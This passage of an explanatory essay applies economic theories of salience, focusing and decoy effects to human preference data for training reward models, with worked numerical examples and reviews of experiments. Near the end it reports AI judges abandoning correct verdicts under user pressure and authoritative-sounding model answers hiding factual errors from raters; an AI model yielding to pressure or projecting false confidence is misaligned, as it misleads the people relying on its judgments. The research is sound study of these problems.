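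The paper's running example is a choice between a French wine worth $30 to the buyer and an Australian one worth $20. In a shop they cost $20 and $10, so both have a utility of 10. The French wine's price is proportionally further from the average price ($20 against $15) than its quality is from the average quality ($30 against $25), so price is salient. With δ = 0.5, the French wine is worth (2/3) × 30 − (4/3) × 20 = −6.7 and the Australian wine exactly 0, so the buyer picks the Australian one. A restaurant charges $40 more for each bottle. The $10 price difference is small relative to prices of $60 and $50, so quality becomes salient and the same buyer orders the French wine.

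Adding a third wine can also cause the switch. Suppose the shop adds a bottle that is also worth $30 but costs $30. Nobody should buy it, but it raises the average price to $20, which makes the French wine's price unremarkable and leaves its quality as the salient attribute. Bordalo and colleagues derive an asymmetry from this mechanism. Adding a bad deal can lead customers to switch to the better, more expensive good, but under their conditions it can't lead them to switch to the cheaper one.

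### What the person has in mind

So far the reference level has come from the goods on display. The broader idea is that it comes from an evoked set, a term from consumer research. John Howard used the term in 1963 for the subset of brands on sale that a buyer would consider. Howard and Jagdish Sheth made it part of their theory of buyer behaviour in 1969, defining it as the brands a buyer finds acceptable for the next purchase.

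In marketing, the evoked set is a shortlist, typically of two to five goods. Economists extended the term to include options the buyer can't choose. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), associate this wider use with an early version of the salience theory. They give the example of an item's regular price, which may influence a shopper even when the item is on sale. In the published version of the theory, the wider set is called the "choice context" and consists of the available goods and the same goods at the prices the buyer expected.

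Expected prices can greatly change how much a person will pay for the same good. In a story by Richard Thaler, a friend offers to fetch a sunbather a cold beer. Suppose the beer is worth $4 to the sunbather and δ = 0.5. According to the formula that Bordalo and colleagues derive, a sunbather who expects to pay $3 at a corner shop will pay up to $3, and one who expects to pay $7 at a resort will pay up to $7. Willingness to pay levels off at $8. If the expected price exceeds $28, price becomes salient and the sunbather will pay only $2.

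An unexpectedly high price has the opposite effect from a high price that everyone expected. The restaurant's customer, who expected to pay $60 for the French wine or $50 for the Australian one, orders the French wine at those prices. If both bottles turn out to cost over $15 more than expected, the French wine's price becomes salient and the customer switches to the Australian one, although the French wine still costs $10 more.

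In *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer later proposed a source for such expectations. Each option reminds the person of similar past experiences, which form a norm that anchors the valuation. A quality or price that differs strikingly from the norm then causes a large adjustment. For annotators, this would mean that the reference level depends partly on the answers in front of them, which determine what they recall, and partly on answers they read days ago. A developer who records only the displayed pair has no data on those earlier answers.

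### Two answers and a remembered third

We can apply the theory to the two chatbot answers from earlier. Answer A scores 7 for accuracy and 5 for presentation, and answer B scores 6 and 8. With the considered weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for presentation, A's utility is 0.2 higher than B's, and A gets 55% of the choices.

Suppose the annotator has only these two answers in mind. Both attributes average 6.5.

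| | Average | Salience for A | Salience for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.5 | 0.5 / 13.5 = 0.04 | 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04 |
| Presentation | 6.5 | 1.5 / 11.5 = 0.13 | 1.5 / 14.5 = 0.10 |

Presentation is salient for both answers. With δ = 0.5, the weight on accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the weight on presentation stays at 0.2. Dividing both by their sum of 0.6 gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Then

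u(A) = (2/3) × 7 + (1/3) × 5 = 6.33 and u(B) = (2/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 8 = 6.67.

Salience theory includes no random noise, so the noise has to come from the Bradley–Terry formula. With β = 1, the gap of −0.33 means A is chosen 42% of the time, so B now wins most comparisons.

Suppose the annotator also remembers a badly wrong answer that scored 1 for accuracy and 6.5 for presentation. Average accuracy drops to (7 + 6 + 1)/3 = 4.67, and average presentation stays at 6.5.

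| | Average | Salience for A | Salience for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.67 | 2.33 / 11.67 = 0.20 | 1.33 / 10.67 = 0.125 |
| Presentation | 6.5 | 1.5 / 11.5 = 0.13 | 1.5 / 14.5 = 0.10 |

Accuracy is now salient for both. Its weight stays at 0.8, the weight on presentation falls to 0.1, and rescaling gives 8/9 and 1/9. Then

u(A) = (8/9) × 7 + (1/9) × 5 = 6.78 and u(B) = (8/9) × 6 + (1/9) × 8 = 6.22.

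The gap of 0.56 gives A a 64% share. The memory restores A's lead but does not remove the distortion, since the true gap is 0.2. A reward model trained on these choices would rank the two answers correctly but exaggerate the difference.

A less extreme memory has a smaller effect. If the remembered answer had scored 4 for accuracy, presentation would have remained salient for both answers and A's share would have stayed at 42%. If it had scored 2, accuracy would have been salient for A but presentation would have remained salient for B, so each answer would have had its own weights and A's share would have been 53%. A's share jumps in this way because the theory discounts attributes by rank. In an online appendix, Bordalo and colleagues replace the ranking with a continuous weighting and report that their main results still hold.

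The choice of scale is a more serious difficulty in applying the theory to AI outputs. Ratios make sense for prices, which have a true zero, but may not for presentation scores. If the developer scored presentation from 20 to 30 instead of from 0 to 10, the two answers would get 25 and 28. The difference would still be three points, but its salience would fall to about 0.03. Accuracy would then become salient, and the predicted share for A would rise from 42% to 64% without any third answer. An analyst would have to estimate the zero point of each scale along with δ.

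### Does a wider range raise or lower the weight?

Two rival theories use only the range of an attribute, not its average. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest utility that the attribute provides among the options. The theories share nearly all of their mathematics, but one assumes that sensitivity to an attribute decreases as its range grows, while the other assumes that it increases. Cunningham (2016) includes both in a catalogue of proposed principles in *Relative Thinking*.

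In the focusing theory of Kőszegi and Szeidl, people pay more attention to attributes on which the options differ more. Each attribute's utility is multiplied by g(Δ), where Δ is the range of that utility across the options and g is an increasing function. Someone comparing California with the Midwest thinks mostly about the weather and gives too little weight to the many attributes on which the regions barely differ.

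Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, instead multiply by w(Δ), where w is a decreasing function. A $10 discount feels smaller to someone considering spending $1,000 than to someone considering $100. They also require w(Δ) × Δ to increase, so that a difference spanning the whole of a wide range still counts for more than one spanning the whole of a narrow range. One function they suggest is

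w(Δ) = (1 − ρ) + ρ / (Δ + ξ),

where ρ sets the strength of the effect and ξ is a positive constant.

The remembered answer is a good test because it widens only the accuracy range, as its presentation score of 6.5 lies between those of A and B. With A and B alone, accuracy scores differ by 1 and presentation scores by 3, so the utility ranges are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for presentation. Adding the remembered answer increases the accuracy range to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8.

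Take ρ = 0.8 and ξ = 0.2. Then w(0.8) = 1.0, w(0.6) = 1.2 and w(4.8) = 0.36. For focusing, let g be 1/w, which rises as the range widens. Multiplying the considered weights by these factors and rescaling them to sum to one gives:

| Theory | Accuracy weight, A and B only | A's share | Accuracy weight with the memory | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.80 | 55% | 0.80 | 55% |
| Salience, δ = 0.5 | 0.67 | 42% | 0.89 | 64% |
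| Focusing | 0.83 | 58% | 0.93 | 67% |
| Relative thinking | 0.77 | 52% | 0.55 | 31% |

The functions chosen here for illustration affect the sizes of the effects but not their directions. Under focusing, the bad answer draws attention to accuracy, which helps A. Under relative thinking, it makes the one-point accuracy difference between A and B look trivial, so B wins by a wide margin.

Salience theory agrees with focusing in this case, but because of the average rather than the range. Suppose the annotator instead remembers two answers with accuracy scores of 3 and 10, both with 6.5 for presentation. The range of accuracy grows from 1 to 7, so focusing and relative thinking predict large changes in opposite directions. The average stays at 6.5, so salience theory predicts no change, and A remains at 42%.

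The theories also make different predictions when one option has a single large advantage and the other has several small ones. Kőszegi and Szeidl describe a laptop that costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months, which comes to $936. A focusing buyer may pay in instalments, because one large payment attracts more attention than 24 small ones. They call this a bias toward concentration. Relative thinking implies the opposite bias. Bushong and colleagues compare an option with advantages of 2 and 3 on separate attributes with an option that has an equal total advantage of 5 on a third. The relative thinker prefers the first option, because w shrinks the large advantage most.

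The predictions of focusing and relative thinking both depend on what counts as one attribute, which neither theory determines. A seller may present $39 a month as $1.28 a day, and a friend may point out that it comes to $936 over two years. The attributes of a chatbot answer are at least as open to interpretation. Presentation could count as one attribute, or headings, bullet points and tone could count as three. Splitting presentation up would reduce its influence under focusing and increase it under relative thinking.

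### Tversky and Simonson's comparisons

Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed an older model in *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) that adds two components. In the first, the background context, such as options the person saw earlier, changes the attribute weights. The second compares each option with every other option on offer and gives disadvantages more weight than advantages of the same size.

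This second component favours options in the middle of the range. Suppose three options score 0 and 2, 1 and 1, and 2 and 0 on two equally important attributes, and, as a simplification, each disadvantage counts double. The middle option gains 1 and loses 2 against each extreme, for a total of −2 across both comparisons. Each extreme option gains 1 and loses 2 against the middle one, and gains 2 and loses 4 against the opposite extreme, for a total of −3. The middle option wins although all three are equally good.

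Relative thinking does not produce this preference for the middle option. As Bushong and colleagues acknowledge, a person who would be indifferent between the three options without relative thinking remains indifferent with it. Bordalo and colleagues criticise loss-averse models for predicting that people favour the middle, since people often choose extreme options. The difference between these theories matters for reward modelling when annotators rank several answers at a time, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. If Tversky and Simonson are right, moderate answers would gain an advantage in such rankings that they would not have in pairwise comparisons.

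### Why a correction needs a theory

Theories of salience, focusing and relative thinking all assume that people have stable values and that only the weights shift. Hyland, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Salient Preference Dynamics*, give conditions under which this separation holds. Suppose a person's preferences are known for every possible way of distributing salience over three or more attributes. If those preferences satisfy six axioms, a single set of value functions underlies them all, and changes in the salience weights alone account for every reversal. But the theorem assumes we already know how salient each attribute was for each preference. A developer's records don't include this information, so the developer has to infer the weights from a theory of what makes an attribute salient.

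The choice of theory can change the answer completely. Suppose annotators who have the badly wrong answer in mind pick A 64% of the time, and an analyst who knows all the attribute scores wants to find the undistorted share. A share of 64% means that accuracy carried eight times the weight of presentation. With the same functions as before, the three theories imply:

| Theory the analyst applies | Corrected accuracy weight | Corrected share for A |
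|---|---|---|
| Salience, δ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 55% |
| Focusing | 0.74 | 49% |
| Relative thinking | 0.99 | 72% |

An analyst who accepts focusing theory concludes that B is slightly better. An analyst who accepts relative thinking assumes that the bad answer made accuracy count for too little, and so moves the estimate even further from 50%. If salience theory is true, the relative-thinking correction makes the estimate less accurate than it would be with no correction.

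The theories also have different implications for how to collect data. Under salience theory, asking how much a person would pay for one good, with nothing else in mind, gives the undistorted value. The good is compared only with having nothing, which is zero on every attribute, so each attribute is twice its average and none stands out. Bordalo and colleagues suggest this as a way to measure quality in the laboratory. Under focusing or relative thinking, this method wouldn't work for answer A, because the utility ranges of accuracy and presentation would be 5.6 and 1.0, so the two attributes would be weighted by different factors.

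Under those theories, it is better to use pairs in which each option has exactly one advantage instead. With two options and two attributes, the larger utility difference is still the larger one after weighting, so the person picks the better option. A and B are such a pair, and in the earlier table A stays ahead under both theories, at 58% and 52%. Salience theory, however, predicts that B will win this comparison. Bushong and colleagues, building on a procedure by Kőszegi and Szeidl, use choices from such pairs to measure utility first, then change the ranges to see whether the weights rise or fall. The procedure does not assume either result in advance, so it suits a developer who has no view on which is right.

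Experiments disagree on whether people give more weight to an attribute when its values span a wider range, as focusing predicts, or less, as relative thinking predicts. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022), for example, supports relative thinking. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, find that people give more weight to attributes with wider ranges when options have four attributes instead of two, or when they choose under time pressure. Chatbot answers differ in many ways at once and annotators often work fast, so focusing may be the better guess for comparisons of these answers. But if the direction of the effect depends on the number of attributes and the time available, a correction fitted to short, simple answers could have the wrong sign for long ones.

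## Choice experiments on decoys, salience and remembered options

Since the early 1980s, marketing researchers have tested how adding a third option changes people's choice between two others, often using a third option that almost nobody would want.

### Decoys and middle options

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices in six product categories, with two numbers describing each product. In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while a rival cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. Some students also saw a decoy, a third beer that cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. The decoy was worse than the first beer, called the target, at the same price, but it was cheaper than the rival. Students picked decoys only 2% of the time, yet adding one raised the target's share by 9 percentage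 points on average. Researchers call this the attraction effect.

Most choice models rule out the decoy effect because they imply regularity, which means that adding an option can never raise the share of an existing one. Luce's choice axiom, on which the Bradley–Terry model rests, is stricter still. Huber and colleagues found a smaller effect when they compared the same students' choices with and without decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoys and 53% when 93 of the students chose again without them two weeks later. Some students were probably repeating their earlier answers.

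The effect also depended on which attribute the decoy was worse on. A decoy that was worse than the target on the target's weaker attribute (quality, for the $1.80 beer) added 13 points. One that was worse on the target's stronger attribute added only 4, which was not statistically significant.

Adding an option that is similar to an existing one and about as good tends to make people choose the existing one less often. This is the similarity effect, as in the red bus/blue bus example. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) gives the example of a buyer who prefers the cheap car once a second expensive, high-quality car is added.

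Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that options would also gain from being in the middle, and tested this compromise effect on 372 students. The calculators in one problem ranged from 8 functions with a 1% chance of needing repair to 40 functions with a 9% chance, and each student saw three neighbouring models. The 16-function calculator got 48% of choices when it was in the middle and 26% when it had the fewest functions. Across five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share by 17.5 percentage points on average, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant.

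Simonson told some of the students that a booklet would list their choices by name and that they might have to defend them in class. This increased the attraction effect by 17 points on average but hardly changed the compromise effect. It is easy to defend an option by pointing to another that is plainly worse. Asking annotators for written reasons, as Wang and colleagues did, might therefore strengthen some context effects while discouraging careless answers. But writing a sentence for an unknown reader is much less demanding than defending a choice in front of classmates, so the effect on annotators could be negligible.

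### The replication dispute

In 2014, two papers in the same issue of a marketing journal questioned whether the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. One of them, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014), reports 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes, of which 11 yielded reliable effects. Given the studies' statistical power, significantly more should have succeeded.

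Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reported 38 studies, many of which let people taste drinks, look at fruit or see photographs of hotel rooms. They also tried to repeat five earlier studies that had found the effect with realistic options, and failed each time. Their results depended heavily on how the options were described:

| Description of the options | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
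|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus pictures or words | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute without numbers | 27 | 0 |

Sometimes the decoy seemed to make people less likely to choose the option it resembled, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. When people could also taste half-strength grape Kool-Aid, the share choosing ordinary grape over cherry fell from 53% to 39%. This drop was just short of statistical significance, and only one of the 27 tests in the last row showed a significant repulsion effect.

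Their most informative experiments kept the options the same and changed only how they were presented. In one, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and half of them could also choose a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. Another 240 people chose between televisions. With numerical ratings of picture quality, the decoy raised the share choosing the television it was meant to favor from 33% to 57%, but with sample pictures that share fell from 53% to 35%. In a repeat with about 4,000 web users, the decoy again raised the share with numbers but showed no effect in either direction with pictures.

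Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. For example, people must not already have a clear favourite, and they must notice that the decoy is worse than the target. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote this reply and consider it a limitation that the literature has therefore studied only people who are close to indifferent. In a Stanford article by Louise Lee (2014), Simonson likewise maintains that the effect still applies, with caveats.

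The condition about noticing the decoy doesn't explain the wheel experiment, where only one person in each format picked the $30 gamble. The condition about favourites is a better objection to the Kool-Aid study. People can split evenly between grape and cherry because they are all undecided or because half firmly prefer each flavour, and in the second case no decoy would change their choices. Preference data for AI systems have the same ambiguity. A win rate of 55% may come from 100 annotators who could each have chosen either response, or from 55 who were sure of A and 45 who were sure of B. Context can influence the first group much more, but the pooled data look the same.

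Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2021) tested for the attraction effect in choices between films in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* and found none. The effect therefore seems real for tables of numbers but close to zero for most options that people see, taste or already know.

### Why numbers make the effect larger

People can compare rates of exchange between attributes when those attributes are given as numbers, but not when the options are flavours such as grape and cherry. Frederick and colleagues illustrate this with three cars: one does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second does 35 and costs $35,000, and the third does 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 between the first car and the second, but $7,000 between the second and the third, which makes the second look like a bargain.

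A numerical decoy can also stretch or subdivide a scale. A beer rated 40 makes the gap between beers rated 50 and 70 look smaller, and one priced at $2.20 divides the gap between $1.80 and $2.60. Diluted grape Kool-Aid is worse than ordinary grape, but it doesn't lie on any scale that runs from grape to cherry.

The important distinction may be between quantities and qualities, with numerals only one way to show a quantity. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) makes this distinction for visual attributes. In *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), the research group Aviz showed options as points on scatterplots and found good evidence of attraction in two of three experiments, while the third was inconclusive. Scatterplots use positions instead of printed values, but they still show how much better one option is than another. Format may not be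 the whole explanation, because Spektor (2022) mentions both numerical attributes and near-indifference between the main options as conditions that seem critical.

### Tests of salience and range

Salience theory makes a prediction about lotteries that prospect theory doesn't. Because it weights combinations of payoffs, it matters whether two lotteries depend on the same draw. Consider again the second Allais choice, between a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 34% chance of $2,400. With separate draws, the most salient combination is $2,500 against nothing, which favours the riskier lottery. Now suppose that one numbered ticket decides both:

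| Ticket | Riskier lottery | Safer lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1–33 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 34 | $0 | $2,400 |
| 35–100 | $0 | $0 |

Ticket 34 is now the most salient. With δ = 0.5, as before, the weighted values are $1,213 for the riskier lottery and $1,235 for the safer one, so people should choose the safer lottery and the Allais paradox should disappear. Under prospect theory, people's choices should not change, because each lottery has the same payoffs and probabilities as before. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in surveys for their 2012 paper, and the results favoured salience theory.

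But the ticket table also splits the 34% chance of $2,400 into two rows. People tend to give an outcome more total weight when it appears in several parts, and this event-splitting effect would also favour the safer lottery. In *Salience or Event-Splitting?* (2024), Loewenfeld and Zheng separated the two explanations and concluded that splitting had produced most of the earlier results. Once they controlled for it, they found no consistent effect of the shared draw. This removes much of the distinctive laboratory support for salience theory in lotteries, but the version for consumer goods needs its own tests.

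Splitting may also matter for annotation guidelines. If attributes behave like events, a checklist that lists headings, bullet points and tone separately will give presentation more influence than one that lists presentation as a single item. Relative thinking also implies this.

In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Jason Somerville varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts.

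The decoy experiments only partly support relative thinking. Adding the beer rated 40 widened the quality range from 20 points to 30, and adding an even worse beer, rated 30, widened it to 40. The theory correctly predicts that both decoys help the $1.80 beer, whose weakness is quality. It also predicts that the worse decoy helps more, but Huber and colleagues found the same average gain, 13 points, with both kinds of decoy. A later study by Huber and Puto found no significant effect of range. Something other than range must therefore contribute to the attraction effect, such as how easy it is to justify choosing an option that clearly beats another.

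### Earlier choices and unavailable options

Annotators comparing two AI outputs, with no decoy present, may have judged dozens of other pairs that day. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) tested whether earlier choices affect later ones, an influence they call background contrast. A hundred students first made three choices between computers. Extra memory cost $4 per kilobyte for about half of them and $0.50 for the others. Everyone then chose between the same computers, with extra memory at $2 per kilobyte. The computer with more memory got 52% of the choices from students who had seen expensive memory and 18% from those who had seen cheap memory. In another experiment, with 220 students, a single earlier choice produced a gap of 62% to 32%.

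These students may have been reasoning sensibly, since earlier prices are evidence of what counts as a good deal. Simonson and Tversky therefore also used gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs, because students could not infer from earlier offers how much a coupon was worth to them personally. A randomly chosen student would really receive one of the gifts. In the final choices, each coupon cost everyone $10 in forgone cash. The gift with more cash was chosen by 73% of students who had earlier seen coupons at $5 each, compared with 47% of those who had seen them at $15.

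The background moved the answers by 26 points, but the experiment had no group without earlier choices, so it can't show which group, if either, was closer to its considered preference. The failed replications of 2014 tested decoys that people saw alongside the other options, so they don't settle whether background contrast is reliable.

Simonson's 1989 study came even closer to a pairwise task. The students chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours, with a 2% chance of corrosion, and one that lasted 14 hours, with a 4% chance. Some also saw a more extreme battery marked as unavailable:

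| Unavailable battery | Chose 12 hours | Chose 14 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 43% |
| 10 hours, 0% corrosion | 66% | 34% |
| 16 hours, 6% corrosion | 40% | 60% |

All three groups chose between the same two options, but the option most people chose was not the same in every group. Under a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the move from 66% to 40% is a change of 1.07 in the utility gap, over five times the 0.2 gap between the chatbot answers A and B. A reward model trained on these choices would assign the change to the batteries.

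Unavailable options don't always have such clear effects. When Simonson and Tversky added an unavailable option that was better in every respect than one of the two available ones, it sometimes helped the available option it beat, sometimes hurt it and sometimes had no effect. Recently seeing an option may also matter less than having it on display. In their experiment with microwave ovens, everyone first studied five models. One Panasonic then got 43% of the choices against a cheaper Emerson, and 60% when the final choice also included a second Panasonic with a much smaller discount. Both groups had just seen the second Panasonic, so remembering it didn't have the same effect as having it among the options. The evidence is modest, with 60 people in each group.

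### Choosing and pricing

The way people express a preference can change it even when the options and background stay the same. Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 and repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes a typical pair of bets, played with chips worth 25 cents:

- The safer bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance in 12 of losing 24.
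- The riskier bet had two chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten chances in 12 of losing 5.

Players were offered two bets, one safer and one riskier, each worth 9 chips on average. They chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. The economists Grether and Plott listed 13 criticisms and artefacts that might explain these reversals and designed their own experiments around them, but the reversals persisted.

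These reversals could arise if people's preferences went in circles, or if people valued a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these causes in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet, meaning that people named a price for it but took a smaller sum instead of the bet when offered the choice. One explanation is that dollar prizes get more weight when the answer must also be in dollars. In line with this, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were not money but items such as cinema passes and dinners.

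Choosing between options biases people toward the attribute they consider most important. In a problem about road safety, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme.

For answers A and B, this suggests that pairwise comparison exaggerates the weight on accuracy. If it raised the weight from 0.8 to 0.9, A's share would rise from 55% to 65%. Ratings might restore some of the weight on presentation, but even if people's ratings and choices agreed, both could be wrong. Slovic argues that people often construct preferences for complex or unfamiliar options while answering, so there may be no earlier preference for a correction to recover. Experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties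 for inconsistency eventually eliminated preference reversals, but this doesn't show whether people discovered what they wanted or merely learned to be consistent.

### Choices among properties with known valuations

Most decoy experiments do not separately measure how much each participant values the options. Dumbalska and colleagues (2020) did so in *A Map of Decoy Influence in Human Multialternative Choice*. According to *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues), participants first estimated what houses were worth. They later saw three properties at a time, each with a rental cost, and ranked them from best to worst value. The best value was the property whose rent compared most favourably with the participant's own estimate.

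Each participant ranked many sets of three properties, in which the third property's rent and quality varied across the full range of possible values. Dumbalska and colleagues could then map how its rent and quality affected the choice between the other two, instead of testing only the few combinations that produce attraction, compromise and similarity effects. They found that all three effects fit a single pattern, in which a property's rent and quality seem further from those of the other properties than they really are.

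The design is useful for studying corrections because an analyst can compare the utilities inferred from choices with valuations collected beforehand. Those valuations are an imperfect standard, because estimating what a house is worth is a pricing task, and the casino experiments show that prices and choices can be inconsistent even without a decoy. But the valuation of a given house stays the same while the third property changes, so differences between sets still reveal the effect of context. The task also presents rent as a number, and numerical formats tend to produce larger context effects than pictures or direct experience.

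### Comparing two AI answers

Attraction and compromise effects can't arise within an isolated pair because, as Simonson and Tversky point out, two options present only one trade-off and neither is in the middle. The effects could still enter data from rankings of several answers, such as those for InstructGPT. Attraction is likely to be weak there for most qualities of an answer, because annotators form an impression of accuracy from reading prose, which is closer to tasting a drink than to comparing ratings of 50 and 70. Length and the number of headings or bullet points are exceptions because they are visible quantities. A very long third answer could plausibly make a moderately long one look concise.

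Background contrast is a greater concern for pairwise data because it can occur without a third answer on the screen. Shuffling the order of tasks helps if annotators then see different backgrounds that bias their choices in opposite directions. In the experiment where students made one earlier choice, they chose the larger memory 62% of the time after one background and 32% after the other, so an equal mix of the two would have given 47%. Shuffling doesn't help when everyone has the same background. If all the answers in a project come from models that use heavy formatting, every annotator gets used to it and the bias remains.

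None of these experiments used long written answers, so measuring the size of the effect for AI outputs requires experiments on annotators. Developers could do this without collecting valuations by giving the same pair of answers to two randomly assigned groups. Just before seeing the pair, one group would judge a series of accurate but plain answers, and the other a series of polished but careless ones. Any difference beyond sampling error in how often the two groups preferred a given answer in the pair would be due to the answers they had judged earlier.

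## Experiments on annotators who compare AI outputs

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when an experimenter secretly swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. After ten of the choices, a new page displayed a single answer and asked why the participant had chosen it. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected, labelled as their selection. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 182, or 91%.

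Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, from 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed 13% of the swaps as they happened. Wu also had AI models sort the written reasons by which answer they described, and then checked the results:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 (9%) |
| Reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
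| Reasons that fit the answer shown instead | 42 (21%) |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 (35.5%) |

The 91% figure therefore overstates how completely people lost track of their choices. Over a third of the reasons fit the original choice, so those participants probably remembered something about it. Only 42 clearly defended the rejected answer. One participant, for example, chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The texts were also short and sometimes alike, since a pair could qualify even if the two answers differed in little more than a tenth of their characters.

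Missing a swap suggests that an annotator remembers the choice poorly or is weakly attached to it, but it does not measure salience. Measuring salience would require keeping both answers the same, making one attribute stand out more, and seeing whether the choices change. Wu changed nothing until after the choice. An annotator could forget a choice moments after giving accuracy its considered weight of 0.8, or perfectly remember choosing answer B for its eye-catching headings.

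Annotation platforms don't swap answers, and they record the original click, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data. It would be more worrying if people chose differently when they saw the same pair again, but Wu leaves testing this to future work.

### AI judges and flipped labels

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, since developers often use them as judges in place of people. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

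The models had an advantage over the human participants because the conversation still contained their original choice and reasons. When Wu had the models state a choice without reasons, acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of them, including DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the claim almost every time.

Open pressure was much more effective. In another condition, Wu named the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and suggested reconsidering. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time, though this figure covers only thirteen of the fifteen models because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. All fifteen are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the rates may be out of date. The result matters mainly for judges that discuss their verdicts with a user or another model, since a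 judge that gives a single verdict never faces this pressure.

To test how much unreliable labels harm reward models, Wu trained models on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF with a random share of the labels reversed. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in a separate test set. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it for one with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scores higher, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

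The Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly this pattern. Reversing a random share s of the labels multiplies a small utility gap by 1 − 2s, so the gap should halve at s = 25%, which lies between Wu's two figures. If 55% of labels favour answer A over answer B, reversing a random quarter of all the labels would lower A's share to 52.5% and the utility gap from 0.20 to 0.10. Accuracy would not change, because it depends only on which answer is ahead, and A would still be ahead.

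Errors do more harm when they cluster in close comparisons. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, both models lost nearly all their signal, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Context effects are likely to cluster in close comparisons, because they mainly influence people who have no clear favourite. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group, which is much more extreme than moving ten percentage points of choices from A to B.

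Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, as one would expect from labels that contain no information. The scores of the picks still rose as the number of answers grew, because adding answers can't lower the highest score, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the picks were steadily improving.

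### Assertive wording

An earlier experiment comes closer to testing salience, because it varied how the answers sounded. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error were:

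| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in the authoritative answers than in the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per row, and they acknowledge they were not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between the columns grows from 5 points to 22, which is hard to attribute to chance.

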